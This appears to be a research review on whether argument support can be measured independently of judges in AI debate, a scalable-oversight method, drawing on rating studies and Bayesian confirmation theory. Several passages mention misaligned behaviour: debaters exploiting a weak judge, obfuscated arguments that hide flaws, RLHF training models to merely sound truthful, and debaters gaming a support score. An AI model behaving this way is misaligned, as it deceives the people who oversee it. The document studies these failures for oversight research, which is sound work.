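# Whether argument quality can be formalised and used to predict debate outcomes

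## What is an AI debate, and what would a measure of support add?

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot answer unaided. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI system, reads the exchange and picks a winner. Developers can then train the systems by rewarding the winner. The method relies on the assumption that the better case tends to win. Testing that assumption requires a definition of a better case that does not depend on who won.

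Debate is one approach to scalable oversight, the problem of rewarding the right behaviour in a model when people cannot reliably judge its outputs themselves. Developers shape language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training pushes the first model towards responses that the second predicts people will prefer. This works as long as people can tell a good response from a bad one. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of judges who rate computer code but cannot tell from reading it whether or how it will run. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) warned that RLHF will train models merely to sound truthful where judges cannot separate true outputs from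 false ones. Most proposals for scalable oversight try to reduce a judgment that people cannot make to easier ones that they can.

### The protocol and its rationale

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a zero-sum game between two agents, each maximising its own chance of winning. Both agents see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." After training, developers can take the agents' answers without running the debate.

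In this original version, the agents choose their answers and may choose the same one, so that no agent has to defend a false answer. Most later experiments assign one debater the correct answer and the other an incorrect one, to measure how often the judge picks the correct one. "Debate protocol" here means the version with opposing answers.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a choice of holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one side no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind, and it leaves out beaches, prices and the weather in February. The full reason for an answer is a tree of every point and counterpoint, which is far too large for a person to read. But if both debaters are strong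 and each picks the most damaging reply, the single line they follow is evidence about the rest of the tree. Similarly, an amateur who watches two professionals play one game of Go learns something about which of them is better, without being able to assess the individual moves.

The argument has a mathematical counterpart. Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below some enormous number, and the judge can only add, subtract and test one number at a time. Alice must also state the count for the lower half of the range, and the judge subtracts it from her total to get the count for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of these two counts is false too, and Bob says which. They repeat the process on that half until the dispute concerns a single number that the judge can test. Irving and colleagues show that, with optimal play, this kind of debate lets a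 judge limited to polynomial time settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Without debaters, the same judge can solve only problems in the class P. They treat the result as an analogy for debates with human judges, who are not algorithms and whose questions can rarely be divided so cleanly.

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a comparison without an opponent, to find out what the opponent contributes to a debate. The judge sees the same two answers but talks to a single expert, the consultant, who defends one of them and has a 50% chance of being assigned the correct one. The consultant may write twice as much per round as a debater, so that the judge reads the same amount under both protocols. The design imitates the worst case of RLHF, in which there is one unreliable expert and nobody to contradict it.

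Consultancy does not show how much the judge already knew. A judge who believed the right answer before the debate can give an accurate verdict without learning anything from it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, therefore asked judges for an answer and a confidence rating before and after the debate. The judge's belief before the debate, called the prior, matters just as much for predicting verdicts.

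### Why the central claim needs a measure

The proposal by Irving and colleagues depends on their central claim that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question.

The claim requires that the debaters can find a refutation and that the judge recognises it, and either part can fail without the other. The first fails when an argument is obfuscated, which *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes as having a flaw that neither debater can feasibly find. The second fails when the judge is biased. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) compares debate to an amplifier, which may extend a strong judge's reasoning and magnify a weak judge's prejudices. When the honest debater loses, the verdict alone is not enough to tell which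 part failed.

Yet the main experimental tests of the claim rely on judges' verdicts. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the Elo system from chess to rate models by the debates they won, with separate ratings for defending correct and incorrect answers. Models had higher ratings when defending correct answers, which suggests that the truth is easier to argue on these reading-comprehension questions. Prior knowledge explains little of the result, since language-model judges that saw only the question and the two answers were right 48% of the time, which is about chance. But both ratings are based on the judge's choices, so they cannot show whether the arguments and evidence in the debate favoured the truth or the judge reacted to something in the way the losing side wrote.

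Honest debaters can win for reasons that have little to do with argument. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* discusses a game in which two people argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel to the judge. The honest player usually wins in informal play. A judge could ruin the game by asking each player to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds. The honest player would then win because human liars invent details slowly, and the result would not be evidence about AI debaters, who may lie fluently.

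Khan and colleagues note that some answers are easier to defend than others, so they compare debaters by having each one argue both sides and averaging the results. This is the right correction for ranking debaters, but it removes the difference in strength between the two sides' cases, which a measure of support would have to capture.

Michael and colleagues came closer when they examined the debates between people in which the judge had chosen wrongly. In 46% of these, the honest debater had failed to put an important argument or piece of evidence on record, and in 33% the judge was at fault for ending the session too early, after one round or straight after a change of mind. The researchers sorted the cases by reading them. A measure of support would sort them by a stated rule, and could also sort correct verdicts, some of which are presumably lucky.

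A measure of support would also apply to questions whose answers nobody knows. Debate is meant for these questions, but *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* points out that there is no way to measure whether a verdict on them is correct. The measure would show whether the verdict followed from what the debaters had put forward, though not whether it was correct.

### The clerk and the till

A small invented case will make the terms concrete. Money is missing from a shop. One debater defends claim C, that the clerk took it from the till, and the other denies C. The record contains four items:

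- (a) The clerk's code opened the till. This supports C.
- (b) Three employees knew the code. This attacks (a), because the code no longer singles out the clerk.
- (c) A customer saw the clerk leave with a cash bag. This supports C.
- (d) A colleague places the clerk in the stockroom. This attacks C.

None of the four settles the matter. To keep debates short, Irving and colleagues want a debater to win by exposing a flaw in any one of the opponent's arguments. That rule fits this case badly, because the defence can use (b) to weaken (a) while (c) stands untouched. For arguments that combine several weak pieces of evidence, they suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if its author has overstated it. They add that only experiments could show whether such debates work. They also worry that many judgments aggregate different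 lines of evidence, whereas a debate explores one. A debater can summarise all the evidence and let the opponent challenge any part of the summary, which works if the parts simply add up but may not otherwise. A measure of support needs an explicit rule for how much support (a) to (d) give together.

### Truth, support, persuasiveness and verdict

Whether the clerk took the money is a question of truth, and neither the record nor the judge can change the answer. UK AISI likewise assumes that the quality of AI outputs in general is knowable in theory, even if nobody can tell what it is at the time. Support is how strongly the evidence and reasoning on record favour C, whoever is judging. Persuasiveness is how far an argument moves a judge towards its side, by whatever means. The verdict is the side the judge picks, and judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the known correct answer.

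These often agree, which makes it easy to treat them as one thing. But any two of them can come apart:

- Truth and support: a camera filmed the clerk emptying the till, and neither debater mentions it. C is true and poorly supported.
- Truth and verdict: in an informal debate on theoretical computer science, which *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* recounts, a lay judge took the liar for the honest debater. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater did not notice and so never corrected the mistake.
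- Support and verdict: a judge who is sure from the start that clerks steal finds for C, whatever the colleague says about the stockroom. Psychologists call this tendency belief bias.
- Truth and persuasiveness: Khan and colleagues found that as consultants became more persuasive, judges became less accurate.
- Support and persuasiveness: Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, rewrote one side's speeches in debates about detective stories, for instance with more jargon or at greater length. Verdicts shifted towards the rewritten side although the evidence in the story was the same.
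- Persuasiveness and verdict: a judge who gives C a 5% chance at the outset and 40% at the end has moved a long way, and still finds for the clerk.

*Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction between cogency and effectiveness. An argument is cogent if its premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient for its conclusion, and effective if it can persuade an audience. Support is close to cogency, but it applies to a claim, given everything both sides have said, rather than to a single argument. The debate literature uses these terms less clearly. Khan and colleagues, for example, measure persuasiveness by how often a debater wins, so their measure depends on the verdict.

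### The problem stated formally

The record of a debate contains the question, the two answers A and B, and all the statements in order. A support measure is a function S that maps this record to two numbers, S(A) and S(B). If S(A) − S(B) is positive, the record supports A more than B. In the till case, A would be claim C and B its denial.

The support measure S must not take the judge or the verdict as an input, unlike the win rate, which is the usual score in debate experiments. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) defines a debate match as a triple (D₁, D₂, J) of two debaters and a judge, and the win rate of D₁ as the share of debates in which J picks the answer that D₁ defends. Replacing J could change the win rate even if every word of the debates stayed the same, but it would not change S(A) or S(B). The paper also assumes that a judge who cannot see the source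 text must decide solely on the quality of the arguments. One could test that assumption with a support measure.

An experiment by Irving and colleagues shows why the condition is needed. Two programs reveal pixels of a hidden handwritten digit to an image classifier, which acts as the judge, and the program whose digit gets the higher score wins. If S were those scores, it would predict every verdict by definition. With six pixels revealed, the honest program won on 88.9% of the images. On many of the other images, the classifier gave a false digit the higher score, typically an 8 where the image showed a 5, and S would repeat each of those errors.

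A measure that meets the condition can be tested for whether it predicts the verdict. The simplest test is a logistic regression in which the log-odds that the judge picks A equal α + β[S(A) − S(B)]. If β is clearly above zero, the judge tends to pick the side with more support. The regression should then also include the judge's prior and the length of each side's speeches, to check whether the measure improves the prediction beyond what they provide.

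A separate test is whether S tracks the correct answer. Researchers can run it only on questions with known answers, by checking how often the side with the higher score is correct. A measure can do well on one test and badly on the other. If judges like long speeches, a word count will predict their verdicts but won't help identify the correct answer. A sound measure will predict verdicts poorly if the judges are careless.

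If developers train debaters by rewarding a high S, or by rewarding wins before a judge who relies on S, the debaters have a reason to find whatever the formula counts and supply more of it. Using verdicts as rewards already carries this risk. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which training against a weaker judge raised accuracy on mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) was asked whether rewarding good debaters also rewards manipulation, and replied that one has to rely on the other debater to point it out. A formula offers this protection only if its score falls when the opponent exposes the trick. If S merely counted supporting statements, a trained debater in the till case would soon learn to raise it by claiming that more customers saw a cash bag.

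## Can arguments be rated reliably?

The simplest way to measure support is to have someone other than the judge read the record and rate each side's case. The two ratings serve as S(A) and S(B). This requires no theory of evidence, and language models can do the reading cheaply. But raters have tastes and blind spots, just as judges do, so their scores are useful only if different raters give similar scores and are actually rating support.

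### Acceptable, relevant and sufficient premises

The test of acceptable, relevant and sufficient premises comes from informal logic, the study of arguments in everyday language. Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair introduced it in the textbook *Logical Self-Defense* (1977). *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) uses a version by the philosopher Trudy Govier. Premises are acceptable if it is reasonable to believe them, relevant if they bear on the conclusion, and sufficient if together they give enough reason to accept it. Irrelevant premises are never sufficient, but acceptable and relevant premises can still be insufficient. In item (a) of the till case, for example, nobody disputes that the clerk's code opened the till, and this fact bears on claim C, but it is not sufficient because three employees knew the code.

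Acceptability is hard to define. *The Problem of Truth for Theories of Argument* (1998) asks whether the premises of a good argument must be true or only acceptable. Checking that premises are true would require the knowledge that the debate is supposed to supply, but raters who check only acceptability may give a false case a high score. Govier, as quoted by Allen (2013), defines an acceptable premise as one that is "reasonable for the person to whom the argument is addressed" to accept. In a debate that person is the judge, so a rater who applied the definition strictly would make the score depend on the judge's beliefs. To avoid this, raters would need to imagine a standard reader instead.

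Sufficiency is vague too. McMaster University's notes on Johnson's criteria explain it as enough types of evidence and enough evidence of each type, but the rater still has to decide how much is enough. Blair himself later concluded, in *Relevance, Acceptability, and Sufficiency Today*, that the criteria still have a place in evaluating arguments, but "in much-modified roles".

### The Wachsmuth taxonomy

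*Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth et al., 2017) surveyed the existing theories of argument quality and combined them into one taxonomy. The taxonomy's main dimensions are cogency, effectiveness and reasonableness. Reasonableness is how far an argument helps to resolve a disagreement. The last column of the table sorts the parts of the taxonomy by whether they concern support or persuasion, but is not itself from the taxonomy.

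| Main dimension | Part | Question for the rater | Mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cogency | Local acceptability | Are the premises worth believing? | Support |
| Cogency | Local relevance | Do the premises bear on the conclusion? | Support |
| Cogency | Local sufficiency | Do the premises give enough reason for the conclusion? | Support |
| Effectiveness | Credibility | Does the speaker come across as an authority? | Persuasion |
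| Effectiveness | Emotional appeal | Does the argument engage the audience's feelings? | Persuasion |
| Effectiveness | Clarity | Is the language correct and unambiguous? | Persuasion |
| Effectiveness | Appropriateness | Do tone and wording suit the topic? | Persuasion |
| Effectiveness | Arrangement | Is the argument well structured? | Persuasion |
| Reasonableness | Global acceptability | Would the audience accept the argument? | Persuasion |
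| Reasonableness | Global relevance | Does the argument advance the discussion? | Both |
| Reasonableness | Global sufficiency | Does the argument rebut the counterarguments? | Support |

Some of these assignments are debatable. A rater can hardly check an argument that is too unclear to follow, and a speaker's credibility is evidence when the speaker is a witness rather than a debater. Global sufficiency matters more in a debate than in an essay, because much of what debaters say is a reply. In the till case, item (b) has almost no value except as a reply to (a).

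A single score for overall quality would mix the two columns, so good delivery could make up for missing evidence. Ratings of cogency and global sufficiency are better candidates for S, if raters can judge them separately from the rest. Wachsmuth and colleagues also published 320 arguments with ratings on 15 dimensions. In *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (2020), Wachsmuth and a co-author found that programs could learn to predict ratings on most of these dimensions moderately well from the text alone. They also warn of a length bias in the data, so the programs may have succeeded partly by counting words.

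### Absolute scores and pairwise comparison

A rater can score each argument separately, say from 1 to 5, or read two arguments and pick the better one. Separate scores are simple to collect, but one rater's 4 may be another's 3, and averaging them assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. *Reproducing the Argument Quality Prediction of Project Debater* (Zelch, Hagen and colleagues, 2025) adds that different studies use different scales, whose scores cannot always be converted from one to another. Picking the better of two arguments is easier, and raters tend to do it more consistently.

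The Bradley-Terry model turns such choices into scores. It gives every argument i a score q_i and assumes that

P(i beats j) = exp(q_i) / (exp(q_i) + exp(q_j)).

The log-odds that argument i beats argument j are the difference in their scores, q_i − q_j, so two arguments with equal scores each win half the time. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the raters' choices most probable.

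Suppose 20 people compare pairs of items from the till case and choose the one that argues more strongly for its own side. Sixteen prefer (c), the customer's sighting, to (a), the till code. Fifteen prefer (d), the colleague's alibi for the clerk, to (a). Only differences between scores matter, so we can set q_a to 0. The odds of (c) against (a) are 16 to 4, so exp(q_c) is 4 and q_c is about 1.39. The odds of (d) against (a) are 15 to 5, so exp(q_d) is 3 and q_d is about 1.10. Nobody has compared (c) with (d), but the model predicts that (c) would win 4/(4 + 3) of the time, or 57%.

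Because the model fills in missing comparisons, researchers can rank many arguments without showing raters every pair. Gienapp, Stein and colleagues used a model of this kind to build Webis-ArgQuality-20, a collection of 1,271 arguments on 20 topics. They needed about 42,000 judgments, and *Efficient Pairwise Annotation of Argument Quality* (2020) reports cost savings of up to 93%.

These scores do not provide a support measure. Adding 5 to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the scores can show that one argument beats another but not that any argument is sufficient. Nor can the scores on each side be totalled, because adding 5 to every score would favour the side with more arguments. The scores also do not account for how arguments interact. People who compared (a) with (c) before reading (b) would have rated (a) too highly. To get S(A) and S(B), raters would have to compare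 the two whole cases, which is very close to judging the debate.

### How well people and models agree

Gienapp and colleagues describe argument quality as hard to measure reliably, but their collection can't be used to measure how often two people agree, because only one crowdworker judged each pair of arguments on each dimension. Their only quality control was to require workers to have an approval rate of at least 95% on earlier tasks.

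*Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* used this collection to test whether models can replace the crowdworkers. Twelve open-weight models compared 13,952 pairs of arguments for logical quality (cogency), rhetorical quality (effectiveness) and dialectical quality (reasonableness). Each model answered "A", "B" or "Tie" three times per pair, and the majority answer counted. The researchers ranked the arguments by fitting Bradley-Terry scores to the models' choices, and compared these rankings with those from the human choices. Meta's Llama-70B did best when the prompt included three examples of human choices.

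| Dimension | Rank correlation with human ranking | Same choice as the crowdworker | Agreement from always answering "A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical | 0.48 | 53.0% | 48.3% |
| Rhetorical | 0.49 | 52.8% | 45.6% |
| Dialectical | 0.46 | 53.0% | 46.8% |

The correlations are moderate, but on individual pairs the best model beat a program that always answers "A" by only five to seven percentage points. The study reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.49, which it calls moderate agreement. Kappa is meant to correct for chance, so random guessing should score about zero, yet in this study it scored 0.29, and always answering "A" scored over 0.41. A score of 0.49 is therefore much less impressive here than on the usual scale. Each pair had only one human rater, so it is impossible to tell how much of the model's disagreement with the raters is error and how much is ordinary disagreement between people.

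The three rows of the table are almost identical. The researchers conclude that no dimension was harder to assess than another, but the crowdworkers and the model may also have formed one general impression and reported it under three names. The prompts did not tell the models to ignore the other dimensions, and the researchers acknowledge that rhetoric may have leaked into the logical ratings. Comparing the human logical and rhetorical rankings would help settle this. Spelling out the parts of the taxonomy as questions in the prompt raised Llama-70B's average rank correlation only slightly, from 0.44 with a plain prompt to 0.47, and lowered the smaller Llama-8B's from 0.26 to 0.06.

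Models agreed with one another far more than with people. The scores from Llama-70B and Qwen2.5-72B correlated at about 0.83 with each other, but each correlated at less than 0.5 with the human scores. Consistency across repeated runs of the same model is even weaker evidence of accuracy. Mistral-7B gave identical answers in all three runs, but with a plain prompt it matched the crowdworkers on only 27% of pairs, worse than guessing.

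Zelch and colleagues found a similar gap when they rebuilt the quality model from Project Debater, IBM's debating system. Scores from both the original and the copy correlated at about 0.53 with human scores on test data. On some 1,100 sentences from other debates, the two models' scores correlated at 0.90 with each other, as one would expect of models trained on the same ratings. The models also shared mistakes, and both had trouble recognising sentences that were not arguments.

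### Model judges in the Touché debates

The arguments in these collections were rated outside any live exchange. Touché, a competition for argumentation software, comes closer to debate. In its 2025 edition, programs argued with a simulated user, using arguments retrieved from a database. Annotators marked each response as passing or failing four maxims of conversation from the philosopher Paul Grice: Quantity (as much information as needed), Quality (truth and evidence), Relation (relevance) and Manner (clarity). Quality is the maxim most similar to support.

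*DS@GT ARC at Touché* (Miyaguchi and Johnston, 2026) compared these official labels with ratings from six large language models. Ratings from pairs of models generally correlated at 0.65 to 0.91 on Quantity, Quality and Relation. The models matched the official labels least well on Quality, with F1 scores of 0.21 to 0.29. (F1 is high only if a model passes most of the responses that officially passed and few others.) A baseline that passed every response scored 0.38. Responses that the models passed on Quality were less likely than average to have an official pass, at 15% to 18% compared with 24% of all responses.

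Much of this seems to come from fluent writing. On Quality, the annotators passed every response from the organisers' simple baseline debater but at most 31% of the responses from any of the team's six language-model debaters. Yet all six scored higher than the baseline when Miyaguchi and Johnston averaged the model judges' scores. Miyaguchi and Johnston suggest that model judges can agree that a response looks convincing even when the evidence does not support it.

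The official labels also reflect things other than support. In one debate the user argued that the Earth is round, and the program, which should have argued the other side, replied with good evidence that it is round. The annotators failed the reply on all four maxims, while all six model judges passed it on all four. Taking the wrong side is a serious fault in a debater, but the reply was true and well supported. If many Quality labels were like this one, the judges' low scores would partly reflect what the annotators meant by "Quality".

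Agreement among the six should also count for less than agreement among six independent judges. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, both from Anthropic, correlated at 0.84. Miyaguchi and Johnston tried to correct the scores with a statistical model that estimates each judge's accuracy from how its votes compare with the others'. With votes from the six large models, this ranked the debaters exactly as a plain average did. A method that uses only the votes cannot detect an error that all the judges share.

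### Rating a defence after questioning

Henselmans and colleagues raised objections to arguments before having them rated. They had nine models give verdicts on 200 moral dilemmas that have no agreed answer. They then used a judge model to identify the type of argument behind each verdict, such as an argument from consequences, and to pose the standard critical questions for that type. After the model under test answered them, two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored each answer and the defence as a whole for acceptability, relevance and sufficiency.

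On a scale from 0 to 1, the models averaged between 0.71 and 0.89. Nearly all defences passed on relevance, and most failures were on sufficiency. For 89.6% of defences, the two judges agreed on whether the defence had failed. But only 18.2% of scored defences failed, and two judges who each failed 18% at random would agree about 70% of the time. The judges agreed less often on the hard cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 failed roughly half the time, and the judges agreed on about 70% of these two models' defences, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

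Low-scoring defences were about as long as high-scoring ones, but they used words such as "may" and "perhaps" about one and a half times as often. Henselmans and colleagues say that their scoring rules do not distinguish justified caution from evasion. This is a problem for a measure of support, because a debater who fairly says that items (a) and (c) "may" point to the clerk could score lower than one who claims that they prove it. Each judge also scored all the criteria together, so a general impression may have influenced the separate scores. Since the dilemmas have no answer key, the study cannot show whether better-defended verdicts are more often right.

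### Scores fitted to verdicts

Some agreement between raters is necessary, because if they disagree widely, a score depends mostly on who gave it. But raters can agree without rating how well an argument supports its conclusion. For example, raters who always preferred the longer speech would agree perfectly, but their scores would reflect only length.

The problem is worse when scores are calculated from verdicts, because they can't then explain those verdicts. In the Bradley-Terry example, 16 of 20 people preferred (c) to (a), which gave (c) a score of 1.39. The formula converts that score back into an 80% chance that (c) beats (a), which is the original 16 out of 20. Saying that people preferred (c) because it had the higher score would therefore be circular. The 57% for (c) against (d) is different, because a new group of raters could prove it wrong. Debaters' Elo ratings have the same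 limitation, since they are calculated from wins with a similar formula.

A model trained on past verdicts may forecast new ones well, and its forecasts can be useful, but it could succeed by detecting a confident tone that judges reward. To show that judges chose a side because its case had more support, researchers need scores from raters who have not seen the verdicts. Even these scores are not quite enough when the raters compare whole cases, because the raters may also favour a confident tone, and their scores would then predict the judges' mistakes too.

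## Can support be expressed as a probability?

Ratings can rank the items in a debate, but they provide no rule for combining them. Probability theory provides one based on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a piece of evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the ratios of all the items gives the support in the whole record.

### From likelihood ratios to a score

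Let P(C) be the probability of claim C before the evidence E, and P(C | E) its probability afterwards. By Bayes' theorem,

P(C | E) = P(E | C) × P(C) / P(E).

The same equation holds with "not C" in place of C. Dividing the first equation by the second removes P(E):

P(C | E) / P(not C | E) = [P(C) / P(not C)] × [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)].

The posterior odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 supports C, a ratio below 1 supports its denial, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. For a second item of evidence, both probabilities in the ratio must take the first item as given. If the two items are independent once we know whether C is true, this makes no difference, and we can multiply the separate ratios.

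The statistician I. J. Good called the logarithm of the likelihood ratio the weight of evidence. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the weights of independent pieces of evidence add up. Ten times the base-10 logarithm gives the weight in decibans, a unit from wartime codebreaking. A ratio of 10 is 10 decibans, and a ratio of 2 is about 3. Evidence with a weight of zero supports neither side, whereas Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero.

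In the till case, suppose a guilty clerk would leave the code record, item (a), with probability 0.8. If only the clerk knew the code, the record would have a probability of, say, 0.08 under any other explanation, and the ratio would be 10. But three employees knew it, which raises that probability to perhaps 0.4 and lowers the ratio to 2. Item (b) already affects the ratio for item (a), so giving it a separate ratio would count it twice.

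Let the customer's sighting (c) also have a ratio of 2, and the colleague's alibi (d) a ratio of 1/3, because the alibi is three times as probable if the clerk is innocent. With even prior odds, the posterior odds are

1 × 2 × 2 × 1/3 = 4/3,

which is a probability of 4/7, or 0.57. So S(A) is 0.57 and S(B) is 0.43. In decibans, the total is 3.0 + 3.0 − 4.8 = 1.2 in favour of C.

Now suppose the customer saw nothing and only repeats what the code record suggested. Given the record, the customer's story is equally probable whether or not the clerk is guilty, so its ratio is 1. The odds become 1 × 2 × 1 × 1/3 = 2/3, so the probability falls to 0.40. The measure now predicts a verdict for the clerk, even though the customer says the same thing.

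These calculations start from even odds because a support measure must not depend on the judge. A judge who initially gives C a 5% chance should end at 6.6% after hearing the original record, and one who starts at 90% should end at 92%, so they reach opposite verdicts on the same weight of evidence. If judges followed Bayes' theorem exactly, their final log-odds would equal their prior log-odds plus the weight of evidence, and a regression on both would give each a coefficient of 1. Real coefficients are probably lower. Howe, Perfors and colleagues note in *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning* that people tend to give too little weight to both their prior beliefs and the evidence, though this varies with the person and the situation. Such judges would still shift towards the better supported side, but by less than they should.

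### Rival definitions of support

Philosophers of science have several measures of how strongly evidence E confirms a claim C. The difference measure is P(C | E) − P(C), the rise in the claim's probability. The ratio measure is P(C | E) / P(C). The likelihood ratio is a third. All three give the same answer on whether E supports C, but they can give different answers on which of two pieces of evidence supports its claim more.

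| Change in belief | Difference measure | Ratio measure | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.60 | 4.0 |
| From 0.90 to 0.98 | 0.08 | 1.09 | 5.4 |

The evidence in the top row is stronger on the first two measures but weaker on the likelihood ratio. It multiplies the odds by 4, from 1 to 4, while the evidence in the bottom row multiplies them by about 5.4, from 9 to 49.

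In *The Plurality of Bayesian Measures of Confirmation*, Fitelson (1999) showed that many arguments about confirmation depend on which measure is used. Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004) report that his analysis gives strong reasons to prefer the likelihood ratio. But in *The Problem of Measure Sensitivity Redux*, Broessel (2013) considered more measures and found that none makes all the important arguments valid.

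The likelihood ratio is useful for scoring debates because it separates the evidence from the prior, and its logarithm adds up across items. On the difference measure, the code record raises the probability of C from 0.50 to 0.67 and scores 0.17. The customer then raises it from 0.67 to 0.80 and scores only 0.13, although both have a likelihood ratio of 2. The customer would get the larger score by speaking first. The choice of measure matters when researchers compare debates, for instance to test whether judges pick A more often when the record supports A more strongly, but it does not change which side the evidence favours in a single debate.

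Even the likelihood ratio depends partly on prior opinion. "Not C" covers several possibilities, such as theft by another employee who knew the code and theft by a stranger who forced the drawer. The code record is quite probable in the first case and very improbable in the second, so P(E | not C) depends on how likely each case was to begin with. Two people who agree on how probable the record is in each case could therefore calculate different ratios because they disagree on how likely the cases were.

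### The Bayesian account of everyday arguments

In *The rationality of informal argumentation*, Hahn and Oaksford (2007) applied this reasoning to the traditional fallacies. Arguments of the same form can differ greatly in strength, even when textbooks treat that form as faulty. Doctors rely on the argument from ignorance "this drug is safe, because trials found no side effects", but few people would accept "ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't", which has the same form.

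The likelihood ratio explains the difference. Suppose a trial detects harm from 90% of toxic drugs and raises a false alarm for 5% of harmless ones. A clean result has a probability of 0.95 if the drug is harmless and 0.10 if it is toxic, which gives a ratio of 9.5 in favour of safety. If nobody has run a trial, the absence of reported effects is certain either way, so the ratio is 1. The ratio is also 1 for ghosts, since people would lack a disproof whether or not ghosts existed. A positive result in the same trial would give a ratio of 0.90 to 0.05, or 18, in favour of toxicity. Hahn and Oaksford (2006) say in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* that positive evidence is likewise stronger than negative evidence for a wide variety of clinical and psychological tests.

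Debaters use arguments from ignorance too. "My opponent has found no flaw in my case" is good evidence only if the opponent would probably have found a flaw if there were one. When an argument is obfuscated, the opponent finds no flaw whether or not one exists, so the failure to find one has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

The 2006 paper also distinguishes how convinced people are after hearing an argument from the argument's force, which is how much it changed their belief. "God exists, because God exists" is logically valid and may leave a believer fully convinced, but has no force because it changes nobody's belief. A measure of support needs something like force, or it will credit debaters for what the judge already believed.

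The Bayesian standard is a theory of how much an argument should change people's beliefs. Hahn (2020), in *Argument Quality in Real World Argumentation*, criticises persuasion research for calling arguments strong because a test group found them strong, which does not establish that the group was right. The Bayesian standard separates support from persuasiveness, but it does not guarantee truth. Hahn compares it to logic, which can show that a conclusion follows from its premises but not that the premises are true. If a debater invents the customer, the calculation still gives 0.57 until somebody lowers the customer's ratio.

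### Do people's ratings match the calculations?

The account would be useful for predicting verdicts if people roughly followed it. *Rational argument, rational inference*, a review of this research, describes a 2005 experiment by Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir in which 73 people rated arguments. They found positive arguments more convincing than negative ones, and their ratings also depended on the source's reliability and their own prior beliefs, as the theory predicts. The model closely matched the ratings, but the researchers had fitted its probabilities to those same ratings, so the match shows only that the theory can accommodate them.

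Harris, Hsu and Madsen (2012) set a harder test in *Because Hitler did it!*, which studied a kind of ad hominem argument that attacks a proposal through a person associated with it. In their first experiment, participants read five short dialogues. In four, one speaker told another that a policy was a bad idea because Hitler had implemented the same policy. The topics were transport, economics, a religion and a ban on smoking in parks. In the fifth, the speaker called a film unsuitable for children because it was one of Hitler's favourites. Participants rated how convinced the other speaker should be that the policy was good or the film suitable.

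Afterwards, participants estimated what proportion of good policies and what proportion of bad policies Hitler had been responsible for. These are the two probabilities in the likelihood ratio, so the researchers could calculate the rating each participant should have given. The calculated ratings accounted for 92% of the variance across topics, with no free parameters to adjust.

The fit is impressive, but it comes from group results on five topics and does not show that the formula can predict how one person will rate one argument. Participants also gave their ratings before their probabilities, so they may have chosen probabilities that justified the ratings. The third experiment partly addresses this concern, because the researchers supplied the frequencies and the ratings still matched the calculations well.

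Harris and Hahn (2009), described in the same review, tested how people combine testimony. Participants learned that police were searching a city for a body and had reports from two or three independent witnesses, none of them fully reliable. A map divided the city into 100 squares, with the squares each witness had named shaded. Participants first saw a map on which the witnesses agreed completely, along with the probability that the police inferred from it, which indirectly showed how reliable the witnesses were. They then judged maps on which the witnesses partly disagreed. The Bayesian formula predicted 91% of the variance in their answers, and a rule that averaged the evidence did much worse. However, the participants knew that the witnesses were independent, while a debate judge usually has to work out whether sources are independent.

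People do not always add evidence up. In *The paradox of argument strength*, researchers compared people who had read one strong argument, three weak ones or all four. The results of one study fit an adding pattern, in which extra weak arguments help, while those of another fit an averaging pattern, in which weak arguments dilute the strong one. The researchers suspect that the weak arguments in the first study were not weak enough, since people rated them 3.14 on average and the strong one 3.92, compared with 2.82 and 4.13 in the second study. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, but if it is right, a debater who adds weak points to a strong case may lose votes while S goes up.

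Marking a side down for weak points can be reasonable. For example, a referee who praises only a candidate's punctuality presumably has nothing better to report. *Damned by Faint Praise* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009) gives a Bayesian account of how such weak praise can count against the candidate. On this account, S may need a likelihood ratio for what a debater left out.

### Where the numbers come from

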